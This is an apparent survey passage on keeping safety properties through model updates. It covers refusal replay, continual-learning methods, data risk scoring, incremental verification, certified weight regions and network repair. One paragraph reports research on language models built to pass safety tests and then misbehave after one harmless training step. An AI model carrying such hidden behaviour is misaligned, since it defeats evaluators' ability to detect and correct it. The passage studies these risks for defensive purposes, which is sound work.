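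### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest remedy is replay, which here means mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making refusals about 5% of the training examples was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Alssum and colleagues tested this kind of mixing on their Llama 2 model in a harder case, where 10% of the user's training data were harmful. With mathematics as the task, harmful answers fell from 76.7% to 5.8%, and accuracy fell from 22.4% to 21.4%.

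Adding more safety examples does not always help. *DataRx* (2026) tested different amounts while fine-tuning Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models on mathematics. Safer models generally refused harmless requests more often. With one safety dataset, a few examples greatly reduced harmful answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again, possibly because the examples covered too few kinds of danger.

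### Continual-learning methods

Replay is one of several methods for reducing forgetting, known as continual-learning methods. Alssum and colleagues compared others, including dark experience replay (DER). DER stores the safe model's scores for possible next tokens as well as the safety examples, and minimises

L_new(θ′) + λ · average of ‖f_θ′(x) − z‖²,

where f_θ′(x) stands for the new model's scores on a stored request x, z holds the safe model's scores, and λ sets how much they count. The scores contain more information than the written refusal, because they also record which other words the model considered.

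The table gives results for Llama 2 after LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data. A-GEM removes the part of a training step that would increase the error on stored safety examples. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal signals on the new data close to those of the original model, and stores no safety examples.

| Method | Harmful answers after maths | Maths accuracy | Harmful answers after programming | Programming accuracy |
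|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

A-GEM had the best balance on these two tasks, but it was less reliable when 10% of the training data were harmful. Its rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on mathematics then rose to 16.6%, compared with 2.3% for DER. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects individual weights, was the worst at preserving safety on both tasks.

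DER also made the model refuse more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, which the table doesn't show. With the partly harmful data, the model refused 14.4% of these requests, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% with LwF. But DER needs few stored examples. Reducing them from 250 to 50 raised harmful answers only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

The benefits also appeared in other models. On mathematics, DER reduced harmful answers from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral 7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% in Gemma 2B. Accuracy fell from 49.8% to 48.2% in Mistral and rose from 30.4% to 32.6% in Gemma. LwF reduced Mistral's accuracy much further, to 36.6%.

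### Adjusting the penalty during training

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, penalise moving away from the original model, but vary the penalty according to the estimated risk s of each batch, from 0 to 1. They minimise

(1 − β) · task error + β · divergence from the original model,

with β = β_min + (β_max − β_min)s.

If the penalty weight β can range from 0.1 to 0.9, a batch with no apparent risk gets a weight of 0.1, and one with a risk of 0.5 gets 0.5. Either a judge model estimates the risk, or a simple classifier does so from the original model's internal signals. Neither has to run after training, so the finished model answers as quickly as before.

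Goel and colleagues tested the method on five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. After training on harmful examples alone, the models gave harmful answers about 97% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning, 4–14% with a fixed form of protection, and 2–9% with the adaptive penalty. They report that task performance stayed competitive on Alpaca and mathematics.

The results on harmful data are weak evidence about accidental loss of safety behaviour. A classifier that works well will rate harmless examples as low risk, so they will receive only a small penalty, but Guo and colleagues showed that such examples can still weaken refusals. The judge model may help more, because it evaluates the model's own answers during training and could detect it if they became harmful.

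### Scoring examples before training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues try to find the risky examples among data that look harmless. They calculate how one training step on an example would change the weights, and compare that change with the directions produced by harmful training and by safety training. For each part of the network m, û_m is the example's change scaled to length one, and h_m and s_m are the harmful and safe directions. The risk score is

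r = Σ (û_m · h_m − û_m · s_m).

A high score means the example pushes the model more towards harmful than safe behaviour. Without the scaling, the method tended to give high scores to examples with short answers, whether or not they did more damage.

To test the scores, the researchers sorted 5,000 examples from Dolly, another public instruction dataset, into five groups by risk and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each group. The share of harmful answers fell steadily from 71.3% after training on the riskiest group to 2.6% after training on the safest. The rate fell at every step in 10 of the 12 combinations of three models, two datasets and two versions of the harmful direction.

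A developer could discard the riskiest examples, but the model would then miss whatever it could have learned from them. The comparison measured harmful answers and not how well each group of examples prepared the model for its task, so the effect on task performance is unclear. The loss could be large for the poison control centre, whose most useful examples may be the ones that weaken refusals.

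The scores partly transfer between models, which would save work. Scores from the 8-billion-weight Qwen model also ranked the groups correctly for the versions with 14 and 32 billion weights. In the 32-billion-weight version, harmful answers ranged from 28.9% after fine-tuning on the riskiest group to 2.0% after fine-tuning on the safest. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen's scores to choose data for Llama 3.1 8B, the order was again correct, but 28.0% of Llama's answers were harmful even after fine-tuning on the safest group.

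## Verifying an updated network by reusing the old proof

A developer who has proved a property of a network must prove it again after an update changes the weights. Much of the old calculation may still be usable, so the second proof can take far less computation than the first.

### How a verifier bounds an output

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one hidden neuron:

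h = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y = 2h + 0.5.

The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 3. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0.5 and 2.5. These few lines of arithmetic prove the property for infinitely many inputs. Carrying ranges through a network like this is called bound propagation.

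Suppose an update raises the output weight from 2 to 2.4. The range of h doesn't depend on that weight, so it still holds. Then y is at most 2.4 + 0.5 = 2.9, and the property still holds too. At a weight of 2.6, the bound becomes 3.1 and the proof fails. The property is also false at that weight, because the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give exactly 3.1. In both cases, the verifier reused the range of h and recalculated only the last step.

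In larger networks, a failed proof often means only that the bound was too loose. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a simple example. Let a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Each of a and b lies between −2 and 2, so adding their ranges bounds a + b between −4 and 4. But a + b equals 2x₁, which always lies between −2 and 2. Adding the ranges does not account for a and b depending on the same inputs. Better verifiers bound each neuron by linear formulas in the original inputs, which takes more computation.

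Linear formulas can't exactly describe a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative, so verifiers also split the problem into cases. For example, suppose the small network gains a second neuron, h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and y becomes 2h + 2h₂ + 0.5. Simple ranges put both neurons between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 4.5 on y, too high to prove y ≤ 3. The verifier can instead treat x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ separately. In each case one neuron is zero and the upper bound is 2.5, so the property holds everywhere.

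A network with n ReLUs could need 2ⁿ cases, so verifiers try to pick the most useful splits and stop splitting a case once its bound is good enough. Given enough time, a complete verifier ends with either a proof or a real counterexample, while an incomplete one may return "unknown".

### Reusing the bounds of each layer

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, store the range of values that the old proof found for each layer. Call these ranges S₁, S₂ and so on. For the new version, the verifier checks each layer g′ᵢ₊₁ separately:

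for every value z in Sᵢ, g′ᵢ₊₁(z) lies in Sᵢ₊₁.

It also checks that the inputs lead into S₁ and that the last layer's outputs are acceptable. If every check succeeds, the property holds for the whole network. Each check involves only one layer, so separate computers can run them all at once.

The method has a fallback if one check fails. Suppose the update changes the hidden neuron in the first example to h = max(0, 1.2x₁ − x₂). Now h can reach 1.2, outside its stored range. The verifier uses the wider range to compute new ranges for later layers, until one fits inside its stored range or the verifier reaches the output. Here the output is at most 2 × 1.2 + 0.5 = 2.9, so the property still holds. If the new output range had violated the property, the verifier would have had to check whether the extra values can occur. In the worst case, it has to verify the whole network again.

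Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that used a camera to steer around a track. Existing tools could not handle the full network, so they verified only the layers after the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image. They fine-tuned those later layers four times in succession. Each new proof took between 4% and 38% as long as the original. These times include only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the saving in total computation was smaller.

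The proofs covered the range of feature values that the researchers had recorded on the track, plus a margin. When later images from the car produced values outside that range, the researchers widened the range and proved the property again for the same network, in 0.2–5% of the original time.

Reusing stored bounds can also waste time. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied a related method on image classifiers with 1,400 to 8,448 neurons. The method stores a range of values at one layer and proves that the rest of the network handles all of them safely. A later problem whose values fit inside that range then needs no further work. With fixed settings from earlier research, this made verification up to 1.9 times as fast when values often fitted, but up to 14% slower when they rarely did. Values fitted more often in networks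 trained to be easy to verify. Das and colleagues propose trying 200 sample problems first and giving up on reuse if too few fit. Their experiments reused bounds between problems on one network, so they are only indirect evidence about updates, but a failed match would waste time after an update too.

### Proving a property for a range of weights

A verifier can also prove a property for many versions of a network at once. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, replace each weight with an interval around its current value. If the output weight in the first example can be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4, y is at most 2.9. After an update to 2.3, the verifier only has to check that 2.3 is in the interval. Wider intervals cover larger updates but loosen the bounds, and an interval that extends above 2.5 can't prove the property in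 this example. When the weights leave their intervals, the verifier builds new ones around the current weights. Other methods instead fix a safe region in advance and keep training inside it.

Wei and Liu add two other ways to save computation. The verifier reuses the old division of the inputs into cases. If only the last layer has changed, it also starts from the stored bounds on the layer before, as we did with h.

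The test network predicted a person's movements for a robot. It had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and its weights changed slightly at each of 100 steps. After each change, the verifier had to show that the predicted speeds and accelerations stayed within limits. When every layer changed, the average check took 11.6 seconds from scratch, 3.9 seconds when reusing the old cases, and 0.43 seconds when also using weight intervals. When only the last layer changed, all the time-saving methods together cut the time from 11.4 seconds to 0.12.

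A check that fast could keep up with a model that adapts during use. But the verifier proved the property for only about 94% of the inputs from scratch and about 93% with reuse, leaving the rest without a guarantee. Reuse also saved less time when the weights changed faster. On an image classifier, where updates again affected every layer, reuse cut the time from 75 to 8 seconds, which might be fast enough between daily updates but not between frames of video.

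### Starting from the old case splits

When a proof needs many cases, finding good splits can take most of the time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IVAN, which saves the old proof's splits as a tree. The root is the whole problem, each branch point splits one ReLU into its positive and negative cases, and the leaves are the cases the verifier proved.

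In the worked example, the original proof needs nine bound calculations, five for the final cases and four for larger cases that had to be split. For the updated network, IVAN can go directly to the five final cases. It can reduce the number of cases further by checking how much each split tightened the bounds in the original proof. One split helped little, so IVAN removes it and keeps only one of the two branches below it. That leaves three cases, and the updated network passes all three.

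A poor choice of tree can waste time but can't produce a false proof. The cases left after removing a branch always cover every input together, and IVAN recalculates the bound for each case with the new weights. If a bound is too loose, IVAN splits that case further, favouring the splits that worked well before.

The researchers tested IVAN mainly on quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits so that a model runs faster. They also changed every weight at random by up to a set percentage. The table shows IVAN's speedup over a fresh proof for five image classifiers. A number below 1 means that reusing the old proof was slower.

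| Neurons | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 2% random change | 5% random change | 10% random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

IVAN's average speedup was 2.4 times for these classifiers under quantisation and 3.8 times for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The largest speedup, about 43 times, was on a hard problem that took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN. Easy problems became slightly slower, but they take so little time that this hardly matters.

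Ugare and colleagues argue that even a 2% random change to the weights is larger overall than the changes from practical methods such as quantisation and fine-tuning. But they did not test fine-tuning, and how far it moves the weights depends heavily on its settings.

They also proved when the old tree is certain to be enough, for updates to the last layer only. If a single output has to stay below a limit, the total change in the last layer's weights must be no larger than

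margin / largest size of the features,

where the margin is the distance between the old bound and the limit. In the first example, the margin is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and h is at most 1, so the output weight can rise by 0.5. A weight of 2.4 is within this limit and 2.6 is not.

A verifier could in principle reuse more than the splits. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also reuses combinations of cases that earlier calculations ruled out, so the verifier can skip them. But it does this for new properties of an unchanged network, and new weights could make a ruled-out combination possible.

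### Comparing two versions directly

Another approach is to prove that the new version stays close to the old one by bounding the difference between their outputs. In the first example, raising the weight from 2 to 2.4 changes the output by 2.4h − 2h = 0.4h, so the new output is at most 0.4 higher than the old one and never lower. The old bound of 2.5 then gives a new bound of 2.9. Bounding each version separately gives a much looser result. The old output lies between 0.5 and 2.5 and the new one between 0.5 and 2.9, so from these ranges alone, the new output could be anything from 2 below the old one to 2.4 above it.

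The same idea works layer by layer. If a and a′ are the values that enter a layer in the old and new versions, the difference after multiplying by the weights is

W′a′ − Wa = W′(a′ − a) + (W′ − W)a.

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of this layer's update. A ReLU never makes a difference larger. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives the example of two identical copies of a network. Tracking the difference between their outputs proves that it is exactly zero, while bounding each copy separately allows differences that can't occur.

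Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) built a tool on this principle in *Revisiting Differential Verification* and tested it partly on networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Developers had pruned these networks, removing some of the weights to make them smaller. The tool typically compared the original and pruned versions more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier.

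That speed applies when the developer wants to prove that the two versions' scores differ by less than a chosen amount. For a classifier, the more useful claim is often that both versions choose the same class, which would rule out negative flips for every input in the set. Tracking differences did not help prove that, and Teuber and colleagues argue that this is a basic limitation of the approach. A tiny difference in scores can change the chosen class when two classes are nearly tied. They therefore propose a weaker guarantee that requires agreement only where the model is confident. Their tool proved this guarantee for over four times as many test problems as α,β-CROWN did.

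More recent work extends the method. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits cases by whether the difference between two runs is positive or negative at a given neuron, which worked better than splitting on either run alone. It compares runs of the same network on different inputs, so it doesn't test whether this split helps when comparing two versions of a network. *SimCert* (2026) compares compressed networks with their originals but gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof for every input.

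Proofs of similarity suit compression, where the new version is supposed to behave like the old one, better than they suit retraining. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for a new scanner wants different answers on the new images, so a proof that nothing had changed would mean that the update had failed. The hospital could still require similarity on images from the old scanner, but the updated model would then keep the old model's mistakes on those images along with its correct answers.

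### The largest networks that verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that current tools attempt. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of its 18 problems allowed only one pixel to change, while others allowed small changes to all 150,528 input numbers. The tools may not have been able to solve every problem within the time limit.

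The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how many of its inputs can vary as well as on its size. An image generator in the competition had up to 68 million weights, but only five inputs could vary. The benchmark for vision transformers allowed every input to vary, and its designers deliberately used shallow, narrow networks with at most 76,000 weights. A sentence classifier had about 4,000 weights. A language model with 8 billion weights is about 58 times the size of the largest network in the competition and about two million times the size of the sentence classifier.

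Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds. They divided the weights between two processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. With this method they completed a proof for an image classifier from the 2024 competition. During case splitting, however, the verifier used most of the memory for numbers it keeps for each neuron, so dividing the weights helped less.

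Better tools may arrive quickly. Two researchers, using an AI coding assistant for two months, built the program that came second in the 2026 competition. The competition also adopted a new format that lets one property refer to several networks, which should make it easier to compare tools that check updates. Proof reuse still lags in scale, since IVAN's largest network had only 9,508 neurons.

Some equivalence checks do work on very large models. The one in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) tests whether two pieces of software implement the same model correctly. That can catch a mistake made when moving a model to new software, but it can't show that fine-tuned weights have kept a safety property.

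Software differences can matter even for small networks. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues had to keep to one software version and set a tolerance for judging counterexamples, because rounding could put an output very close to a limit on either side of it. A developer who wants a proof to hold after a software upgrade should therefore leave a margin between the network's outputs and the limit.

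### Updates and properties beyond the reach of reuse

Reusing the old proof works best when the update is small. A merged LoRA adapter can change nearly every weight in a layer, so each weight needs an interval wide enough to cover its change. If these intervals make the bounds too loose, the verifier has to start again. None of the three reuse methods was tested on LoRA.

If an update changes the network's structure, a verifier can no longer reuse most of the old proof. Cheng and Yan's ranges belong to particular layers, Wei and Liu's intervals to particular weights, and IVAN's splits to particular ReLUs. Comparing the two versions directly allows slightly more structural change, because a verifier can pad a narrower layer with zeros, but Teuber and colleagues' method still requires both versions to have the same number of layers.

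The hardest obstacle for language models is stating the property to be proved. "The score stays above the alarm threshold when every pixel varies by up to 1%" translates directly into inequalities, but "the model gives no dangerous advice" would first need a precise definition of every request that seeks dangerous help, in any wording, and of every answer that provides it. Teuber and colleagues describe the general problem of specifying what a network should do as at most partly solved.

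A developer could use a judge model instead of a definition of danger, but the proof would then show only that the judge classifies the answers as safe, and judges make mistakes. A developer could also try to prove that the new model refuses whatever the old one refused, which doesn't require defining danger. That proof would still have to cover two models with billions of weights, and even if it succeeded, the new model could give every dangerous answer that the old one gave.

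## Limiting changes in advance so that a property must hold

A developer who reuses an old proof must still run a check after every update, and the check can fail. Alternatively, before updating the model, the developer can prove the property for a region of weight values around the current ones, then force every update to stay inside that region. Every version in the region has the property, whatever data or training method produced it.

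Testing the current model can't replace such a proof. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that a model's answers can't show whether it will stay well behaved after an update or has hidden harmful behaviour that one harmless training step would bring out. The researchers also built language models that passed standard tests of safety, honesty and privacy, then misbehaved after a single such step. They designed the models to do this, so the experiments don't measure how common the problem is.

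### Clamping an update to a box

The output layer of the network from the previous section is y = wh + b, where h lies between 0 and 1 and the property is y ≤ 3. The current weights are w = 2 and b = 0.5. If w can range from 1.8 to 2.3 and b from 0.3 to 0.7, the largest output is 2.3 + 0.7 = 3, so the property holds for every pair of weights in this box. If an update would move a weight outside its range, the developer sets it to the nearest end of the range, which is called clamping.

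| Proposed w, b | Largest output | Clamped w, b | Largest output after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2, 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 2.6, 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.3, 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 2.6, 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.3, 0.3 | 2.6 |

The last update was harmless, but clamping changed it anyway. For positive w, the exact condition is w + b ≤ 3, whose diagonal boundary a box can't match. This property doesn't need the box's lower limits, but even without them, w would have to fall to 2.3. Developers accept such unnecessary changes because clamping treats each weight separately and takes almost no time, whereas the exact safe region of a deep network has no simple shape.

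Unlike Wei and Liu's weight intervals, the box stays where it is and the update has to give way.

### What the guarantee covers

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define an update method as δ-safe if, for every possible new dataset,

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ.

Here θ′ is the updated list of weights, φ measures how badly the model does on an input x with right answer y, and E is the average over the old task's data. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, δ = 0.1 guarantees at least 90% accuracy on the old task. A locally invariant domain, the researchers' term for a kind of safe region, is a connected region of weights in which this bound always holds.

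The definition doesn't require good performance on the new task, because nobody can guarantee it on arbitrary data. A method that never changes the model satisfies the definition if the old model was accurate enough. A hospital that clamped its updates would know the lowest accuracy to expect on images from its old scanner, but the updated model might be no better on images from the new one. The guarantee would also no longer hold if the patients or images at the old scanner changed.

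### Searching for a useful box

A box that contains only the current weights is safe but rules out every update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest region T that meets the requirement:

maximise size(T), subject to average φ ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

Bound propagation can check a box, which gives each weight a range, using at most four times the computation of running the network normally. If the lowest possible score for a test case's right class is higher than the highest possible score for any other class, the model gets that case right everywhere in the box.

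This way of counting also limits negative flips. No update inside the box can make the model wrong on a case that the proof covers. So if the old model is 95% accurate and the proof covers 90% of cases, at most 5% of all cases can become negative flips.

The search for a large box balances two aims by maximising

size(T) + λ(δ − bound),

where the bound is the highest average φ that the calculation allows. The search alternates between adjusting the ranges and adjusting λ, which grows while the bound is above δ and so pushes the ranges to shrink. Accuracy changes in jumps, which gives the search no direction to follow, so it uses the probability of the right answer instead. The final proof uses accuracy itself.

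A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In the small network, suppose w can move by up to a in either direction and b by up to c. The property requires a + c ≤ 0.5, and the box with the largest area has a = c = 0.25. But if the next task needs a change only in w, a box with a = 0.45 and c = 0.05 is more useful because it lets w move by up to 0.45 instead of 0.25, even though its area is little more than a third of the largest box's.

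Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues had the same problem. Their search kept widening the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output, and the boxes that worked best for the next task appeared early. So they save several boxes during the search and later choose the one that best suits the new data.

A sample of the future data helps much more. In one test, a network trained on one pair of handwritten digits had to learn a second pair. It reached 20% accuracy on the new digits with an ordinary search for the largest box. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the old digits raised this to 39%. When the researchers used examples of the new digits to decide which weights should be free to change, and froze 82.5% of the weights, accuracy reached 73%. Standard deviations between runs were large, at about 15 to 25 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any future data, but if a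 developer has no idea what is coming, the box may leave little room to learn it.

### From a sample to all future cases

The bound is an average over a sample, while the definition concerns every case the old task could produce. To allow for an unlucky sample, the developer has to meet a stricter limit. If φ lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

average φ on the sample ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N),

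where N is the number of cases and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. To guarantee 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, the proof must show at least 93.9% on a sample of 1,000 cases, or 91.2% on 10,000. With only 100 cases the correction is 12.2 percentage points, so even a perfect score would not be enough.

The cases must be independent draws from the old task's distribution, so a developer can't pick out the hard ones. They also can't be used to choose the box, because the search could then fit the box to those particular cases. Saving several boxes requires a slightly larger correction. For ten boxes to all be valid with 95% confidence, each needs a β of 0.005, which raises the correction for 1,000 cases from 3.9 to 5.1 points.

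Measures with no upper limit, such as the usual training error, need an artificial cap before this formula applies.

### Results on digits, photographs and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first trained a small network on ten digits, two at a time. When they gave the network the pair each digit came from, every method they compared did well. When the network had to classify digits as odd or even, or choose among all the digits so far, average accuracy fell for every method as the tasks accumulated. Their method was competitive with elastic weight consolidation and similar approaches, and it was the only competitive method with useful guarantees. An earlier method that also trains inside weight intervals tended to produce intervals too narrow to be useful.

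Storing old examples helped considerably, because the researchers could then recalculate the box around the current weights when the old one left too little room for change. With 15,000 stored examples, their method beat A-GEM on the hardest version of the task.

For photographs, they trained a larger network on the first pair of classes and then retrained only its final part. At telling animals from vehicles, their method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives, although its guaranteed minimum was below the accuracy the other methods achieved in practice. The guaranteed minimum is low because it has to hold for the worst weights in the box, which training rarely reaches.

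The text experiments used commercial and open language models, but only to turn each text into a list of numbers. The researchers froze the language model, trained a single linear layer to recognise hate speech in one dataset, and calculated a box for only that layer. They then updated the layer on five other datasets. Accuracy on the new data sometimes fell slightly, but the guarantees on the original data stayed high enough to be useful. Tests on sentiment in several languages gave similar results. This is good evidence that the method works for a content filter built on top of a language model, but the experiments did not test what the language model would write after fine-tuning.

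Depth is the main obstacle to going further. If a signal passes through ten layers that each multiply it by 1, and each multiplier can vary by 10%, the output can be anywhere from 0.35 to 2.59 times the signal's original size. Bound propagation produces an even wider range than this real one. *BARRIER* (2026) describes a method for making a model forget a chosen concept. The method avoids some of this problem by limiting how much an update can change one layer's response to selected signals.

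Ranges in the early layers widen the final bounds most, so the search keeps those ranges narrow, and in a deep network the early layers can end up almost frozen. This is a serious drawback for the hospital, because Lee and colleagues' results suggest that adapting to a new scanner calls for changing the first layers.

### Rules about actions

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, extended the method to reinforcement learning, where a property can concern what an agent must never do. One test environment was Frozen Lake, a grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. For every square next to a hole, they listed the safe moves and required the agent's most probable move to be one of them.

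To prove this for a box of weights, they put a lower bound on the total probability of the safe moves. Suppose two of the four moves are safe. If their total probability is above 2/3, at least one of them must have more than 1/3, while each unsafe move has less than 1/3, so the most likely move is safe. With M safe moves, the threshold is M/(1 + M).

The agent learned one lake and then trained on a second with different holes. The table gives averages over ten runs on the smallest lake.

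| Method | Safe choices next to holes, old lake | Journeys without a fall, old lake | Reached goal, old lake | Reached goal, new lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

SafeAdapt clamps the weights after every training step, so a strong reward can't override the limit as it can outweigh the penalty in elastic weight consolidation. Its guarantee needs no sampling correction because the list includes every dangerous square, but making such a list requires someone who can list all the situations and knows which actions are unsafe in each. The agent must also always take its most probable move, because if it sampled moves according to their probabilities, it could still step into a hole.

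The guarantee does not cover reaching the old goal, and the success rate there fell from 100% to 90%. An agent that walked in circles forever without entering a hole would satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also does not cover the new lake's holes. On larger lakes, SafeAdapt stayed perfectly safe on the old task but did somewhat worse than the other methods on the new one.

### Correcting the network during retraining

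Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, store a certificate for each property instead of fixing a region of weights. The certificate contains the range of values that the old proof found for each neuron, similar to the ranges that Cheng and Yan reuse. During retraining, the developer adds a few examples from the inputs that each property covers, labelled by the old network, and a penalty discourages neurons from leaving their stored ranges on those inputs. If a new proof of a property still fails, the method adjusts individual neurons to restore the property.

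To see how the last step works in the small network, suppose retraining changes w to 2.6 and leaves b at 0.5, so y can reach 3.1. The stored range for y, 0.5 to 2.5, is only 2 wide, but 2.6h + b varies by 2.6, so no value of b can make it fit. The method therefore relaxes the range as far as the property allows, say to between 0 and 3. Then b can be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the method picks the midpoint, 0.2. This keeps the new value of w, which the box would have clamped.

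The researchers tested aircraft collision-avoidance networks, image classifiers and an income classifier. The properties included never giving a certain piece of advice and giving the same answer for men and women who are otherwise alike.

| Networks | Properties before | Kept with ordinary retraining | Kept with this method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, this method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
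| Collision avoidance | 42 | 37 | 42 | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Digits | 25 | 0 | 25 | 46.9% | 74.7% |
| Photographs | 25 | 0 | 25 | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Income | 10 | 10 | 10 | 81.9% | 82.6% |

The method kept all 102 properties, but the added examples alone had kept 101. Only one network needed its neurons adjusted, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. For photographs, accuracy fell more when the developer still had 20% of the old data. It was 39.8% with the full method, compared with 46.8% with ordinary retraining, which kept only 4 of the 25 properties.

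Unlike a safe region, this method offers no guarantee before training that it will succeed. Any certificate that remains after training is valid, but the method may fail to restore a broken one. Pham and Sun say the developer may then have to train a new model from scratch.

Another experiment shows that a model can keep its proven properties and still get much else wrong. Pham and Sun taught a network the digits 0 and 1, proved that its answers were stable around 25 images of them, and retrained it four times on new pairs of digits. All 25 properties still held, but the final network was right on only 64% of zeros, 78% of ones, and none of the digits from 2 to 7. Keeping a fifth of the old data raised its overall accuracy from 34.2% to 89.5%.

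### Repairing a property that is already false

A safe region has to start from a model that has the property. If the model violates the property, the developer can first look for a small change that makes it hold. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) turns this search into a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

Suppose w = 2.6 and b = 0.5, so y reaches 3.1 when h = 1. The output is a straight line in h, so it stays below 3 if both its ends do. The repair therefore needs changes Δw and Δb with

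0.5 + Δb ≤ 3 and 3.1 + Δw + Δb ≤ 3.

The smallest total change is 0.1, for example by lowering w to 2.5.

Earlier layers are harder to repair because their weights affect both the values of neurons and which neurons are on. In h = max(0, x₁ − x₂), changing the weight on x₁ alters the value of h and the inputs for which h is zero. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by using two copies of the network. The first keeps the old weights and determines which neurons are on, and the second computes the values. If x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 1, the neuron is off. Raising the weight on x₁ to 1.2 would turn it on in an ordinary network, but in the second copy it stays off. When the repair changes only one layer of the second copy, each output therefore changes linearly with that layer's weights, and the programme finds the smallest repair of that layer or proves that none exists.

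They tried to repair an image classifier with 727,626 weights that was right on only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult photographs. For seven of the ten layers they tried, they found a repair that got every one of these photographs right. They proved that no such repair existed for two layers, and the attempt on the remaining layer ran out of time. The best repair lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 and 15.4 points for two versions of fine-tuning. Even the smallest change to the weights can therefore do harm, and the loss was often much larger when they repaired an early layer. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presents a later method that aims to keep repairs local as well as small.

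Repairs can also cover infinitely many inputs. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions where the output is linear, so checking the corners of each region is enough. Finding these regions is practical only for lines and flat slices through the input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten flat slices of a collision-avoidance network with five inputs in 21 seconds. The repair also fixed 5,176 of 5,466 other violations and made none of 5,466 correct answers wrong, whereas fine-tuning made 650 wrong. The property was then true on the ten slices but still false elsewhere, including at the 290 remaining violations.

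Fine-tuning can improve accuracy more than repair does. In one experiment, repairing a digit classifier along 100 lines between clear and foggy images raised its accuracy on other foggy digits by 43–46 points, depending on the layer repaired. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings raised it by 60 points. Both methods reduced accuracy on clear digits by similar amounts, but fine-tuning gave no guarantee for the points along the lines.

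### Attempts with large language models

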